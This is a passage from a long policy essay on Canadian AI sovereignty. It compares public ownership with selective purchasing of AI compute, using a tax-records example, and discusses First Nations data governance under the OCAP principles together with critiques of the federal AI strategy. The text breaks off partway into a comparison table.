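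Unlike bitumen, data remains in Canada after a company copies it, so Canadians could still build on it. But the profit from processing it goes abroad, and renting a data centre to a foreign firm would keep little of that profit in Canada. Naing also points out that Canadian-funded AI relies on poorly paid workers overseas to label its training data. Canadian ownership, public or private, would not fix that unless the owner also changed how it trains its models. Schneier and Sanders say the Swiss avoided such labour with Apertus.

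In *Canadian AI*, Wilson and Chernomas (2026) worry about the scale of private building and describe an "investor frenzy" with no connection to what Canadians need. Federal records that the Canadian Press obtained show AI data-centre proposals with a combined demand of more than 20 GW, about as much power as all Canadian households use. That is roughly 25 times the sovereign capacity expected by 2030 and more than three times what the government thinks commercial users will need by then. Many of these projects will probably never go ahead, since developers often propose more than they can finance or connect to the grid. But even a tenth of the proposed capacity would be over 2 GW, and private investors would have chosen most of its customers.

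A Policy Options article makes a related case for putting public computing first, partly because large private data centres could take electricity that climate projects need. Perspectives Journal's *Do Neoliberals Dream of AI Growth?* (2026) recommends that Ottawa plan for long-term infrastructure rather than quick commercial returns. Senator Andrew Cardozo is leading a campaign for Canada Post or another Crown corporation (a state-owned company) to take charge of the country's digital sovereignty, according to *Senators, experts push for public ownership of digital industries, AI data centres* (Legree, 2026).

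The government can say that it already owns part of the industry. Trinh (2026), in *Canadian taxpayers now own a part of Cohere AI*, called the October investment in Cohere a big step toward digital sovereignty. The investment is part of a funding round that Cohere says could reach $7 billion, according to Potter (2026), in *Ottawa’s $1.6 billion stake in Cohere*. A small shareholder has some influence, but far less than the public control that Schneier and Sanders want. The planned supercomputer comes closer, but it will provide computing power for other people's models, and there is no public model to run on it.

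### The doubts about a public model

Schneier and Sanders estimate that Apertus performs a year or two behind the major commercial models, which they consider "more than adequate" for most uses. But AI changes so quickly that a model that far behind may be able to draft a letter but not handle a whole case. The gap will also grow unless the government keeps paying to retrain the public model, so the policy will cost more than a single inexpensive training run.

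Schneier has a partial answer. At a Munk School event on 30 March, he said that smaller models were catching up with the largest ones and that a public model could serve as a "bargaining chip" against commercial suppliers (Lowey, 2026, *Fully sovereign AI is not possible for Canada*). The bargaining point is a good one, because a supplier has less room to raise prices if a department can credibly switch to a free model, even if the department never switches.

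The government's record with large digital projects is a more serious problem. Khan reminded the same audience of the ArriveCan app, which involved massive overspending and contractor fraud, and of the Phoenix payroll system, which has affected more than 483,000 public servants and cost over $3.5 billion. Janice Stein, the Munk School's founding director, added that too few people in government understand how to build AI systems. The Swiss had two leading technical universities and an experienced supercomputing centre to do the work. Canada has comparable researchers at Mila, Amii and the Vector Institute, and they would probably do better with a public model than an ordinary government department would.

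### Where the two camps agree

Both camps think that locating a data centre in Canada does not give Canadians control. ITIF cites a federal white paper that makes the same point about data residency. Schneier and Sanders, in the other camp, discuss OpenAI's offer to help countries build their own AI infrastructure, and argue that the company would remain under American law even if it moved its data centres to Canada.

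Federal rules on where data is stored may have increased the dependence they were supposed to limit. According to Code for Canada's *The Digital Sovereignty Playbook*, Ottawa required departments to keep sensitive data in Canada, but few Canadian companies could compete, so the work went to American firms with Canadian data centres. Amazon, Microsoft and Google reportedly hold 85% of the country's public cloud market.

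Ottawa put money toward Cohere's computing. CoreWeave, an American company, built and operates the associated capacity in Canada, according to BetaKit's *What Canada’s AI strategy gets wrong about sovereignty*. The government could therefore point to a Canadian customer and machines on Canadian soil, even though an American company ran the machines.

Geist (2026), in *The Three Branches of Digital Sovereignty*, argues that even the Compute Access Fund's new Canadian-ownership rule falls short of the government's own standard. ITIF would expect this, because it thinks the owner's nationality is a poor guide to who can access the data. Schneier and Sanders would object that the owner is still a private company.

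The two sides also accept that Canada will continue to depend on foreign suppliers for some things. Schneier told the Munk School audience that only China could conceivably build every layer of AI for itself. The Canadian Shield Institute's *What Canada Can Learn From Europe on Digital Sovereignty* (2026) quotes the federal definition of digital sovereignty, which requires only that Canada can make independent decisions "regardless of where technologies are developed, hosted, or supported". Both sides could accept that definition, so it can't settle which of them is right.

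### A test case: running a model on tax records

Suppose a federal department wants a model to read 30 million tax returns each spring and flag those a person should check. If each return with its attachments comes to 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), the job is 150 billion tokens. A server with eight H100 GPUs can process very roughly 20,000 tokens a second with a model the size of Apertus, so ten servers would need about nine days. They would draw around 0.1 MW. At Bell's cost per megawatt, that much data centre capacity comes to about $4 million.

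**Buying selectively.** ITIF does not include tax records on its short list for the strictest controls, although it would allow a rule requiring especially sensitive records to be stored in Canada. A department that followed its advice would probably rent a leading American model through a hyperscaler, hold its own encryption keys, and write audit rights and an exit plan into the contract. It would get the best quality available and could start soon after signing.

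Holding the encryption keys would protect the department less than usual. Encryption works well for stored files, but a model has to process the readable text of a return, so the provider's machines must decrypt it first. Some newer chips can keep data in a sealed area that the provider's staff normally can't see into. The department should insist on that feature, but it would then depend on the chip's design as well as on the key. It could also still lose access to the model in the middle of tax season.

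Khan would decide differently. He suggested at the Munk School that financial data might justify Canadian-owned infrastructure, even with a "sovereignty premium", the extra cost of buying Canadian. The department could then run a Cohere model on a Canadian company's servers. Khan said in March that ThinkOn, an Ontario company, was the only Canadian firm with federal approval to sell cloud services, so the department would have little choice of supplier. Two people who both favour buying selectively could therefore disagree about the same tax records, because the principle "control only what matters" doesn't specify what matters.

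**Owning publicly.** The department would buy the ten servers and run Apertus on them. It would not have to wait for the supercomputer in 2031 or for a Canadian model, which could take years. Setting up and securing the system would still take longer than signing a cloud contract. A model a year or two behind should be able to copy figures from a tax slip, but it might miss a deliberately disguised scheme.

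The department could measure that loss by running both models on returns its auditors have already checked. If, for example, 1% of the 30 million returns contain serious errors, and the American model catches 90% of them while Apertus catches 85%, Apertus would miss 15,000 more bad returns each year. At $2,000 in unpaid tax per return, the loss would be $30 million a year, several times the cost of the servers. If the two models score about the same, the cheaper and more independent one is clearly the better choice.

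Public ownership would leave some risks in place. According to a federal statement that ITIF cites, attackers got into Canada Revenue Agency accounts in 2020 with passwords people had reused on other sites. Moving the records to a government server would not stop an attacker from logging in with a stolen password. A small public team may also be slower than a hyperscaler to notice an intruder. The servers would still contain American-designed chips, although chips the department already owned would keep working if Washington blocked sales of new ones.

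**Renting with a backup.** Policy Options (2026) proposes judging sovereign AI by whether a hospital or tax agency "can keep operating under stress". It uses "minimum viable sovereignty" to mean the least capacity needed for this. A department that rents an American model with no fallback fails that test. It could pass by keeping the ten servers and a copy of Apertus ready and practising the switch to them once a year. ITIF would have little reason to object, since it wants operators of critical systems to plan for the loss of a provider. At around $4 million plus staff, this backup looks like good value for tax records.

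Advocates of public ownership would still object that outside experts could examine a rented commercial model only as far as the company allowed. A taxpayer whose return the model flagged might want to know what it was trained on and whether it treats some groups unfairly. With Apertus, which comes with its code and training data, experts could look for an answer, though explaining a single decision would be hard even then. Buying from Cohere instead of an American company would not necessarily give them more access.

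## First Nations data governance and the OCAP principles

First Nations claim the right to govern data about themselves, which is usually called Indigenous data sovereignty. The best-known Canadian form of this claim is OCAP (ownership, control, access and possession). It is based on whom the data describes, whereas the federal government, ITIF and the supporters of public ownership disagree about which institution should control Canada's computing and data.

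The First Nations Information Governance Centre (FNIGC) maintains and teaches OCAP. It is a non-profit that got its mandate in 2009 from the Assembly of First Nations (AFN), the national organisation of First Nations chiefs. FNIGC describes its work as technical and apolitical. It does not speak for First Nations, and each First Nation can interpret the principles in its own way.

FNIGC's *Exploration of the Impact of Canada's Information Management Regime on First Nations* (2022) defines First Nations data broadly to include information about First Nations people, such as their health and housing, information that comes from them, such as languages and songs, and information about their reserves, traditional lands and waters. A pollution reading from a river on a Nation's territory therefore counts, even though it is not about any person.

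### The four principles

FNIGC's *The First Nations Principles of OCAP®* explains what each principle would mean for the diabetes records of a First Nation's members in a provincial database.

Under the ownership principle, a First Nation collectively owns its information, in the same way that each patient owns their personal details. Canadian law has no obvious place for collective ownership of this kind. Copyright protects what an author creates, and a statistic such as a diabetes rate has no author. *AI Reflections* (2025), from UBC CTLT Indigenous Initiatives, a teaching unit at the University of British Columbia, makes the same point about intellectual property generally.

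Control means the Nation decides what happens to the records at every stage, from the design of a study to the destruction of the files.

Access has two sides. The Nation must be able to see the records wherever they are, and it decides who else may see them.

Possession is physical control of the records. The committee that wrote the principles in 1998 began with only ownership, control and access. It called them "OCA", partly as an allusion to the Oka Crisis of 1990, an armed standoff over Mohawk land in Quebec. It soon added possession because an owner without it depends on whoever has the files. According to FNIGC's *Ownership, Control, Access and Possession (OCAP™)* (2014), First Nations have little or no control in practice over data held by others, particularly governments.

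Bonnie Healy, then operations manager of the Alberta First Nations Information Governance Centre, said that leaving out one OCAP principle would be like leaving out the East or the North from the Four Directions. In practice, many First Nations do without possession for now because they lack the money, staff and secure equipment to store health records themselves. They contract with an outside organisation, called a "steward", to look after the data on their instructions.

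A Canadian-owned data centre under Canadian law would meet the strictest standard in AI for All but could still fail all four OCAP principles. A First Nation whose records are stored there might have no say over them and no right to see them.

### Where OCAP came from

In 1994 the federal government launched three large health and social surveys that would follow people over several years, but it left out First Nations people living on reserves and in northern communities. Two years later, the AFN chiefs' health committee called for a First Nations survey. The first round took place in 1997 and included Inuit. The survey's steering committee came up with OCAP. By the 2008–10 round, the target was 30,000 people in 250 communities.

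The big national surveys left First Nations people out, yet many felt "researched to death" by outsiders who chose the questions, kept the results and built careers on them. In one of the worst cases, Richard Ward, a researcher at the University of British Columbia, collected 883 vials of blood from the Nuu-chah-nulth of Vancouver Island between 1982 and 1985 for an arthritis study that Health Canada funded with $330,000. He took the vials with him to the University of Utah and then to Oxford.

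FNIGC reports that Ward published more than 200 papers using the blood, on subjects including HIV/AIDS and population genetics. He also used it to support his theories about migration across the Bering Strait, which contradict Nuu-chah-nulth beliefs about their creation. The donors had agreed to arthritis research, and nobody asked them about the other uses. The blood was returned to the west coast in 2004.

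### Why removing names is not enough

Privacy law deals with information about an identifiable person. Once a federal department removes names, birth dates and other identifying details from a file, the Privacy Act gives it little reason to withhold the rest, even though the file may still show which community the people belong to.

Suppose a published table reports that 40 of the 200 adults in a named community misuse prescription drugs. Although nobody can tell who the 40 are, an employer who has seen the table may hesitate to hire anyone from the community, including the other 160.

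In a similar case in the 1970s, researchers announced the results of an alcohol study of Barrow, Alaska, at a press conference in Philadelphia. The study named no residents, but FNIGC says that, as a result, people from the town and nearby communities suffered stigma and Standard & Poor's lowered the municipality's bond rating.

In 2001, Health Canada began giving Brogan Inc., a consulting firm, the prescription drug claims of First Nations people covered by federal health benefits. Officials removed personal identifiers but left in community identifiers. Brogan sold access to pharmaceutical companies. Health Canada told the Assembly of First Nations about the arrangement in 2007, after agreeing to continue it for another five years. It reasoned that nobody's privacy was at stake once the names were removed, and that Brogan could have obtained the data through an access-to-information request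 anyway.

OCAP gives the community its own interest in such a file, in addition to each patient's right to privacy. But collective control can conflict with what individuals want. A patient may want to join a study that the chief and council refuse, or a council may want to suppress findings that embarrass it. FNIGC treats the claims that OCAP stifles or biases research as myths. It answers that research ethics always involves weighing benefits against harms, and that First Nations leaders are accountable to their members for how they weigh them.

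The First Nations health survey is good evidence on whether First Nations control biases research. A Harvard team reviewed the 2002–03 round and found that it was technically rigorous and that First Nations owned the whole research process. But one well-run survey can't show that every council would publish unfavourable findings. FNIGC's checklist for agreements includes a sensible compromise, weaker than a veto, that gives the community a chance to comment before publication.

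### Approvals, agreements and data centres

Many First Nations organisations have copied the health survey's simple approval system. FNIGC approves access to national data, and regional First Nations organisations approve access to regional data. Nobody may use data about a single community without that community's direct consent.

First Nations rely on contracts when someone else holds their data. Five Mi'kmaq First Nations on Cape Breton, in Nova Scotia, wanted to know whether changes to their clinics were improving people's health. Their partnership, Tui'kn, matched clinic records with the federal register of status Indians and added provincial health-card numbers to find their members in the province's hospital and billing databases. An insurer and a university did the technical work under contract. The matched data stays separate from the general provincial system, and any of the five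 Nations can end the agreement and have its data removed.

The Chiefs of Ontario made a broader agreement with the Institute for Clinical Evaluative Sciences (ICES), a private research institute with data on diabetes, cancer and much else. The agreement covers any data at ICES that could identify a First Nations community, even when the province owns the database it came from. ICES must protect a community's identity as strictly as it protects a patient's.

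These agreements take a lot of work. Petroni, a First Nations policy analyst, told Windspeaker that staff are "repeatedly drafting data sharing agreements" and waiting on other organisations' approvals (*Data access delayed or denied has serious implications for First Nations*). A small Nation may have one person to do this alongside several other jobs.

Regional data centres would let Nations share that work. Alberta's chiefs created one in 2010. FNIGC's *First Nations Data Governance Strategy* describes a plan for a national network of these centres. FNIGC and its regional partners delivered the plan to the federal government in spring 2020, a year early. First Nations would run the centres, which would supply statistics, advice and storage to every Nation in their region.

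Funding has been harder to secure. In August 2022, FNIGC received $50.1 million from Budget 2021 to begin the first phase, less than half of what the Compute Access Fund has awarded to 89 companies. That phase set up ten regional teams to ask First Nations what they wanted from their centres, and a national team to coordinate the regional ones. British Columbia's team was to use part of its share to write a business plan for permanent funding, according to the BC First Nations Data Governance Initiative's *About the BC Regional Information Governance Centre (RIGC)*.

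Federal funding for the plan expired on 31 March 2025. AFN's *Implementation of the First Nations Data Governance Strategy* (2025), a resolution adopted that November, calls for a second phase to pay for demonstration projects. FNIGC has another federal agreement, worth $19.9 million from 2019 to March 2029, but Indigenous Services Canada's *Grants and Contributions* lists it as core funding. At about $2 million a year, it could help keep FNIGC running but could not pay for a network of data centres.

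### A university asks for diabetes data

Suppose a First Nation of 1,500 people runs its own clinic, and 180 of its patients have diabetes. A university team wants five years of those patients' records to find out why so many of them develop kidney disease.

The team has to ask the chief and council for consent, because the clinic manager cannot give it for the Nation. Hiring a First Nations researcher does not count as consent either, because that researcher does not answer to this community. The university's ethics board also reviews the study, but its approval does not replace the Nation's.

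The council then negotiates. It might agree to the study if the records stay on the clinic's server, the team takes away only totals, and the community hears the results first. The contract would list the permitted uses and require new consent for anything else. The university would report who had looked at the records and tell the Nation about any breach.

Two years later the team returns with a software company and a proposal to train a model on the same records to predict which patients will develop kidney disease. Under the contract this is a new use, so the request goes back to the council, even though the university's lawyers might see no problem because the names have been removed and the subject is still diabetes.

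The council would have good reason to be careful. In the early 1990s the Havasupai Tribe in Arizona approved a diabetes study by Arizona State University researchers. Researchers then used the data without the tribe's consent to publish work on inbreeding, migration and schizophrenia.

A model also creates a problem that the first contract did not have to solve. If the Nation withdraws from an ordinary study, the university can delete the records. Deleting them from a server does not remove what a model has already learned from them. The council would need terms for the model as well as for the data, perhaps like these:

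| Term | Kidney study | Prediction model |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted use | Finding causes of kidney disease in this community | Predicting kidney disease at named clinics |
| What may leave the Nation's server | Totals | The trained model, after tests that it does not reproduce patients' records |
| What the Nation gets | Results and training for clinic staff | Free use of the model and a share of sales |
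| If the Nation withdraws | The university deletes any copies | The university stops using the model or retrains it without the records |

Free use matters because companies often build health products with Indigenous communities' data and then charge more for them than those communities can afford, as the Diné/Navajo geneticist Krystal Tsosie argued at Mila in July (BetaKit's *How Indigenous technologists are building data sovereignty into AI*).

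The council may have little bargaining power. If the company already has records from 50,000 other patients, the Nation's 180 would make up about 0.4% of the total, and the company could leave them out. The model might then work less well for the Nation's own patients, so refusing has a downside. If 40 Nations of the same size negotiated together through a regional centre, they would bring 7,200 patients, about 13% of the total, and the company would have a much stronger reason to accept their terms.

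### OCAP's standing in law

No federal statute makes OCAP binding, but a Nation can enforce the terms of a contract, and some have passed their own privacy and access laws. The main federal research-funding agencies have an ethics policy with a chapter on Indigenous peoples. However, FNIGC found in 2014 that the policy treated OCAP as only one consideration and required researchers to check whether it fitted their university's rules. The name "OCAP" does have legal protection, as FNIGC's registered trademark since 2015.

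First Nations also base their claim to control their data on section 35 of the Constitution Act, 1982, which recognises and affirms Aboriginal and treaty rights. FNIGC argues that these rights include self-government, that a government can't govern without controlling its own information, and that federal information laws may therefore be unconstitutional.

Canada's 2021 Act on the United Nations Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples strengthens this argument. It requires the federal government to work with Indigenous peoples to make federal laws consistent with the Declaration, and to carry out an action plan. The Declaration does not mention OCAP, so First Nations derive their data rights from broader ones, such as the rights to self-determination and to take part in decisions that affect them. Measure 30 of the action plan, published in June 2023, specifically promises "sufficient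 sustainable support" for Indigenous data sovereignty, but the funding for the regional centres ran out less than two years later.

Measure 30 is a promise of capacity and does not change the laws on information. Progress on the plan as a whole has been slow. Justice Canada's *Action Plan implementation* counted 8 of 181 measures as complete in 2026 and another 91 as underway.

### Data the government already holds

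OCAP is weakest where the federal government holds the data. One department alone had 210 data banks on First Nations, according to FNIGC's *Barriers and Levers for the Implementation of OCAP™* (2014). Under the Access to Information Act, the public can request federal records, and officials must release them unless an exemption applies. The Act covers federally held information other than personal information, according to an FNIGC guide for First Nations (2024). The government may therefore have to release a table about a named community to anyone who requests it.

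A better contract with the department would not help, because the Act overrides it. The Act lets the federal government protect information that other governments give it in confidence, but in 2014 its definition of "aboriginal government" left out the great majority of First Nations. Nova Scotia and Alberta recognised all First Nations as governments under their own access laws. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Access to Information Review Indigenous-specific What We Heard Report* records that the federal definition came up again in consultations on the Act.

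Widening the definition would only partly fix the problem, because the drug claims that Brogan sold came mostly from pharmacists and so were not information shared in confidence between governments.

FNIGC proposed in 2022 that the Crown act as the steward of First Nations data instead of its owner, and said this could start almost immediately without new legislation. Stewardship could stop departments from selling or sharing data on their own initiative, as Health Canada did. But by FNIGC's reading of the Act, it would not stop someone from filing an access request. Stopping such requests would require Parliament to change the law, or the data to move to an organisation that the Act does not cover.

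The same law can make it hard for First Nations to see their own information. Tui'kn had to file an access request to get the federal register's files on its members. First Nations also need hundreds or even thousands of federal documents to pursue some historical claims against Canada. They have to request these documents from the government they are making the claim against, according to *Canada’s Conflict of Interest in Controlling First Nations’ Access to Information*, a paper from the Union of British Columbia Indian Chiefs.

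OCAP applies only to First Nations. Inuit left the health survey before its second round and set out their own approach in a national research strategy in 2018. The Manitoba Métis Federation uses similar principles but replaces "possession" with "stewardship".

### Applying the principles to AI

Jonathan Dewar, FNIGC's chief executive, discussed OCAP and AI on a University of Ottawa researcher's podcast on 4 November 2026. PolCommTech's *Indigenous Governance, Digital Sovereignty and AI Policy* (2026) summarises his view that the principles offer a foundation for thinking about collective rights and accountability as AI blurs the line between a tool and a decision-maker. If a federal department used a model to decide which patients on reserves get paid travel to a hospital, for example, a Nation would want to know who had trained the model on its members' claims and who would be accountable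 for a wrong refusal.

Dewar also discussed gaps in the Sovereign Compute Infrastructure Program, the federal programme for the planned supercomputer. Possession is likely to be difficult, because a Nation that trained a language model on the machine would have to put its recordings on a system that someone else operates. It would need a contract much like the ones on Cape Breton and in Ontario.

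The AFN chiefs' 2025 resolution, *Support for a First Nations Approach to Artificial Intelligence*, calls for a First Nations policy, based on OCAP, that would require openness about how developers build and run AI and guarantee payment for First Nations data and knowledge. It also calls for a national strategy on AI and First Nations data by December 2026.

Some Indigenous developers are keeping possession of data by building small tools designed to run inside the communities that use them. Participants in a training programme presented such tools at the July gathering at Mila, including a dental-care app that stores health data locally. A tool like this app requires very little compute and no outside data steward.

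## The Open Canada critique: for whom is the AI sovereign?

Open Canada, the magazine of the Canadian International Council, asked whom Canada's sovereign AI is for, and other writers raised the same problem in the months after the strategy came out. Some started from Indigenous ideas of sovereignty, one compared AI with drinking water, and a legal clinic checked the strategy line by line. They broadly agree that the government set out to protect Canada from foreign control without settling how much control First Nations would have inside Canada.

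### Deciding before anyone collects the data

First Nations data governance begins before data is collected, while arguments about sovereign clouds mostly concern data that already exists. *Indigenous Data Sovereignty* (Carroll, Duarte and Liboiron, 2024) describes a right to "govern the collection, ownership, and application" of data about Indigenous communities, their lands and their non-human relations. A community that governs collection can refuse a study, change its question, or decide that some knowledge should not become data. At Mila's Indigenous AI gathering in July, Krystal Tsosie also talked about communities setting the research questions themselves, according to BetaKit.

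Suppose a health agency wants a speech-recognition tool so that elders can describe their symptoms in Anishinaabemowin. It asks a First Nation for 300 hours of recordings from its archive, most of them of elders telling stories. Many Anishinaabe storytellers tell certain stories only in winter, and some stories may belong to particular families. If the First Nation's council decides what to share before the agency builds a dataset, it can hold those stories back and ask elders to record ordinary conversations about health instead, which would probably make a better tool for a clinic. If the agency copies the archive first, the council can only negotiate over the copy, and once a model has been trained on a winter story, nobody can limit its use of that story to winter.

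The Government of Canada instead starts with adoption, then moves to trust and finally to sovereign infrastructure, with no step for permission to collect data.

In *Canada's AI strategy reads like old news*, the political scientist Wendy Wong objects to the same starting point without relying on First Nations governance. Wong says Canadians already have more AI around them than they asked for, in chatbots, cars and facial recognition, and calls embracing it before anyone has worked out how to govern it "unwise, if not simply irresponsible".

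### When is it too late?

It is already too late to protect some data. UBC CTLT Indigenous Initiatives points out that researchers have only recently had to get informed consent, so older collections contain material that nobody could gather in the same way today. Institutions published much of it and later digitised it, and bots collecting AI training data have probably copied whatever was freely available. Policy Options describes companies using Indigenous languages, traditional knowledge and oral histories to train commercial systems that give the communities little or nothing back. Neither source estimates how much First Nations material is in any particular model. That would be hard for an outsider to estimate because most large developers don't publish their training data.

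Putting consent first in a 2026 strategy would not have recovered any of this material. The communities need other remedies, such as payment, removal from future training sets or free use of the resulting models. The "too late" argument is much stronger for data not yet collected, including the transcripts and records that new AI services will create in clinics and government offices.

The government has a reasonable answer even on this point. The strategy did not have to present things in the order they will happen. Building a data centre does not collect any data, so Ottawa could spend four years building compute while it negotiated rules for Indigenous data, and finish the rules before the compute was ready.

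This answer works less well for adoption, because the government has set a target of 60% of businesses using AI by 2034, up from about 12%. That means adding roughly six percentage points a year. If standards for Indigenous data took until 2029 and adoption grew steadily, about 30% of businesses would be using AI before the standards existed. Many would have signed contracts and built their records around particular products by then, so new rules would cost them more to follow.

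### Recognition without control

*Who Actually Decides?* (Maleki, 2026), a September editorial for the Canadian Science Policy Centre (CSPC), proposes a test for the strategy: "recognition without control is not sovereignty." Its first example is water. Bill C-37, the proposed First Nations Clean Water Act, would affirm First Nations' jurisdiction over water on their lands and comes with enforceable standards and $4.6 billion. But provinces would still issue the licences that determine who can take the water. A Nation could therefore have recognised authority over a river and still be unable to refuse a licence. This issue is part of the dispute over Wonder Valley, a very large data centre planned in Alberta.

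Maleki finds the same gap in Europe's attempts at digital sovereignty. In 2020 European cryptographers designed a private way for phones to warn people that they had been near someone with COVID-19, but a Californian company's specifications determined how such apps would work for hundreds of millions of Europeans. Europeans had the expertise, but the makers of the phones' operating systems set the terms on which the apps could run.

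The episode also shows that a government's control over technology does not guarantee better protection for its people. France wanted an app that reported to a central server and asked Apple to relax a Bluetooth restriction that got in the way, but Apple refused. Many privacy experts preferred Apple's approach, so a foreign company may have protected French users' privacy better than their elected government would have. Maleki's point still holds, because the French government had no way to overrule Apple. But a First Nation that gains control over data could also make worse choices than the outsider it replaces, and its members would need ways to challenge those choices.

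Maleki acknowledges that water licensing and cloud jurisdiction are different problems. The case for early control of data is stronger because a river can recover after a province cancels a water licence, but cancelling a data agreement doesn't bring back copies already made of a Nation's records.

The editorial also offers a more practical test from people who spent two decades helping First Nations end long-term drinking-water advisories. By this test, a project succeeds only if the community can build it, own it and stand behind it. At Middle River, British Columbia, the sign announcing the boil-water advisory carried the words "Issued by: Tl'azt'en Nation", and members of the Nation took it down themselves when the advisory ended.

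Suppose a company gives a First Nation a free AI system that ranks tenants' housing repair requests. In the first year, the Nation would count toward the government's adoption target, which tracks only whether it has started using AI. In the third year, the company retires the product, and the housing office finds that it can't export its repair history or explain to tenants how the system ranked their requests. Maleki would count this as a failure, because the editorial measures success by whether systems are still running years later under their owners' control.

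Maleki wants communities to control their own "data spaces", each covering one sector, and to connect them with others if they choose. Hyperscalers could take part only under binding, verifiable rules. The first data space would cover water. For example, ten Nations along a river might each keep their own sensor readings and agree to share them with one another. They could then show how an upstream licence affected all of them without giving the licence holder their full records. Towns downstream would also need to know about a toxic spill, so the agreement should require the Nations to release emergency readings to everyone.

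Maleki acknowledges that these arrangements would cost money. Hyperscalers are cheaper and more reliable, and they have experts whom a small community can't easily hire. Neskantaga First Nation in northern Ontario is in the thirty-first year of a boil-water advisory. A community in that position, Maleki writes, may reasonably prefer working infrastructure over sovereign infrastructure, and self-determination has to include the right to make that choice.

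The editorial reports no new data on how community-controlled systems perform. Its European evidence comes from *The Privacy Paradox*, an analysis that Maleki co-wrote. The water test draws on more experience, but a treatment plant changes slowly, whereas a community may have to replace an AI model every year or two.

### Which government is the outsider?

*Beneath the cloud, the land* (Hogan-Stacey, 2026), an essay for the Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives, compares two ideas of sovereignty. Digital sovereignty usually means a state's right to a digital space that its citizens control and can use, that reflects its values, and that other states can't influence. FNIGC's definition of data sovereignty refers to the "recognized right and legitimacy" of a First Nation to exercise authority over its own affairs, govern itself, and be free from interference.

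Each definition combines authority at home with protection from outsiders, but they differ on who the outsiders are. The federal government is concerned about the US government and American cloud companies. A First Nation may share those concerns, but its outsiders also include the federal and provincial governments. Health Canada, for example, gave Brogan the drug claims of First Nations patients without any foreign government's involvement.

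Hogan-Stacey writes from a Haudenosaunee perspective and warns that ideas of sovereignty vary as much as Indigenous communities do. In this view, any discussion of First Nations digital sovereignty has to start from local protocols and the Nations that hold the rights. Even a well-intentioned single federal standard for "Indigenous data" could therefore be a problem.

National borders can also fit Indigenous nations poorly, as they do the Haudenosaunee. Akwesasne, a Mohawk community, spans Ontario, Quebec and New York State. Suppose its health workers on both sides of the border want one shared record of diabetes in local families, and they put the server in a community building on the New York side. Under the Compute Access Fund's definition, that server would not be sovereign, because it isn't in Canada. A commercial data centre in Toronto could qualify even if nobody at Akwesasne had any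 say in running it. Ottawa would have a fair reason for its rule, since American courts could order the community to hand over the data. But the community might prefer that risk to splitting its families' records in two.

### What the strategy promises Indigenous peoples

In the strategy's passage on Indigenous leadership in AI, the Government of Canada promises self-determination in Indigenous settings and shared training standards, and adds only one key action, which concerns Indigenous-led work on culture and language. This work could be valuable, especially for languages with few remaining speakers, but it leaves out health, housing, land and child welfare, where governments hold much of their data about First Nations.

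Because the passage is in Pillar 2, outside the plans for sovereignty, it is easy to read as cultural policy. The law firm Blakes' summary for businesses, *Canada’s AI for All Strategy*, lists Indigenous-led projects alongside French-language tools, gender-based analysis and a creative technology programme, all as ways to make AI reflect Canadian culture, languages and values. First Nations claim their data as governments, which is hard to see in a list about cultural diversity.

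CIPPIC, a public-interest technology law clinic at the University of Ottawa, compared the strategy with 31 recommendations from its own brief to Parliament. It found 16 of them in the strategy, including Canadian data sovereignty. Indigenous data sovereignty was among the 15 it marked as missing. The clinic found that the strategy mentions Indigenous leadership, but not OCAP or legal rights over Indigenous data.

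The strategy's omission of the term OCAP matters less than its lack of enforceable rights. A government could follow all four OCAP principles without naming them, and naming them wouldn't guarantee that it followed them. But a Nation can't enforce a promise to "support" self-determination in court if a department trains a model on its members' files without asking. CIPPIC calls the whole strategy "legally thin", so First Nations are not the only people in this position. The Council on Foreign Relations describes Canada as deliberately choosing sovereign capacity, narrower laws and coalitions on particular issues over comprehensive AI legislation.

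Canavera (2026), in *How Data Unites Canada's Arctic, AI, and Ocean Ambitions*, reads the strategy more generously. Canavera argues that the strategy, Canada's Arctic foreign policy and a report on the Arctic marine economy all depend on northern data, and so all need Indigenous data sovereignty as a foundation. This is compatible with CIPPIC's finding, because Canavera explains what the government will need for its plans to work in the North, while CIPPIC checked what the government had promised.

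The government's best defence is that OCAP belongs to First Nations alone, while the strategy's passage also covers Inuit and Métis. Inuit and the Manitoba Métis Federation have their own approaches, so adopting OCAP for everyone would have imposed one people's rules on the other two. The AFN chiefs are also calling for a First Nations policy on AI, and Ottawa would look foolish if it announced the rules first. On this view, a short passage that supports self-determination leaves room for each people to write its own rules.

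That defence explains why the passage is general, but not why it is limited to "Indigenous settings". Most First Nations people live off reserve. Suppose a Winnipeg hospital trains a model to predict which emergency patients can safely go home, using records of 100,000 visits, 15,000 of them by First Nations patients. The hospital is probably not an Indigenous setting, so the promise might not apply. FNIGC defines First Nations data by whom the data describes, so its definition would cover the records of those 15,000 visits wherever the hospital was.

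The promised training standards could close this gap if they applied to the data wherever anyone used it. The government would also need to say who "shares" them, because a standard that federal departments and companies agreed between themselves would be very different from one that a Nation could refuse.

Evan Solomon, the minister responsible, has acknowledged "scar tissue", according to BetaKit's July coverage of the Mila gathering. The admission is welcome but commits the government to nothing. The November rules for the Compute Access Fund are a better guide to policy. They show that the government can define sovereignty in detail when it is deciding whom to pay. Geist lists four conditions for a sovereign supplier, which cover its incorporation, ownership, computing and data storage. None concerns the people whom the data describes.

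Provinces are using the word in a similar way. Animikii, an Indigenous-owned technology company, writes that "sovereignty" in Saskatchewan's framework for data centres refers to Canadian sovereignty, and that the province only "encouraged" partnership with Indigenous peoples. It asks whether such frameworks will only keep data in the country or also give Indigenous nations the right to consent to what companies build on their territories.

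### Can national control serve First Nations control?

The two kinds of control can work together. CSPC's *Building Canada's AI Advantage Through Indigenous Innovation* argues that keeping Indigenous data on secure Canadian platforms protects it from foreign extraction. A small First Nation without its own servers has to store its data on someone else's. If it chooses an American cloud company, it has to consider Canadian law, American law and the company's own policies. With a Canadian supplier that has no American parent or business, it usually wouldn't have to consider American law, and it could set the other terms by contract.

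Federal money could also help First Nations own the machines. A data-centre company owned by a First Nation and incorporated in Canada appears to meet all four conditions for a sovereign supplier. Its customers could claim up to 80% of their computing costs from the Compute Access Fund. A regional group of Nations could use that advantage to win paying customers and spend the income on storage for its own members' records. This would give those Nations possession as well as the other three OCAP principles.

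The subsidy suits companies better than governments. A band council that wanted computing for its own clinic would not qualify, because the fund is for incorporated companies with an AI product to sell. The council could set up a company, but a small tool that runs on a few local machines might never reach the $100,000 minimum in costs.

National control leaves some things unchanged, which is the first argument against relying on it. The table compares four places where a First Nation's health records might be stored. It assumes that the Nation has a good contract with any private supplier and that the Canadian supplier has no significant ties to the United States.

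| Who holds the records | Can a US order reach the holder? | Can a Canadian court order reach the holder? | Does the federal access-to-information law apply? | Can the Nation take the records back? |
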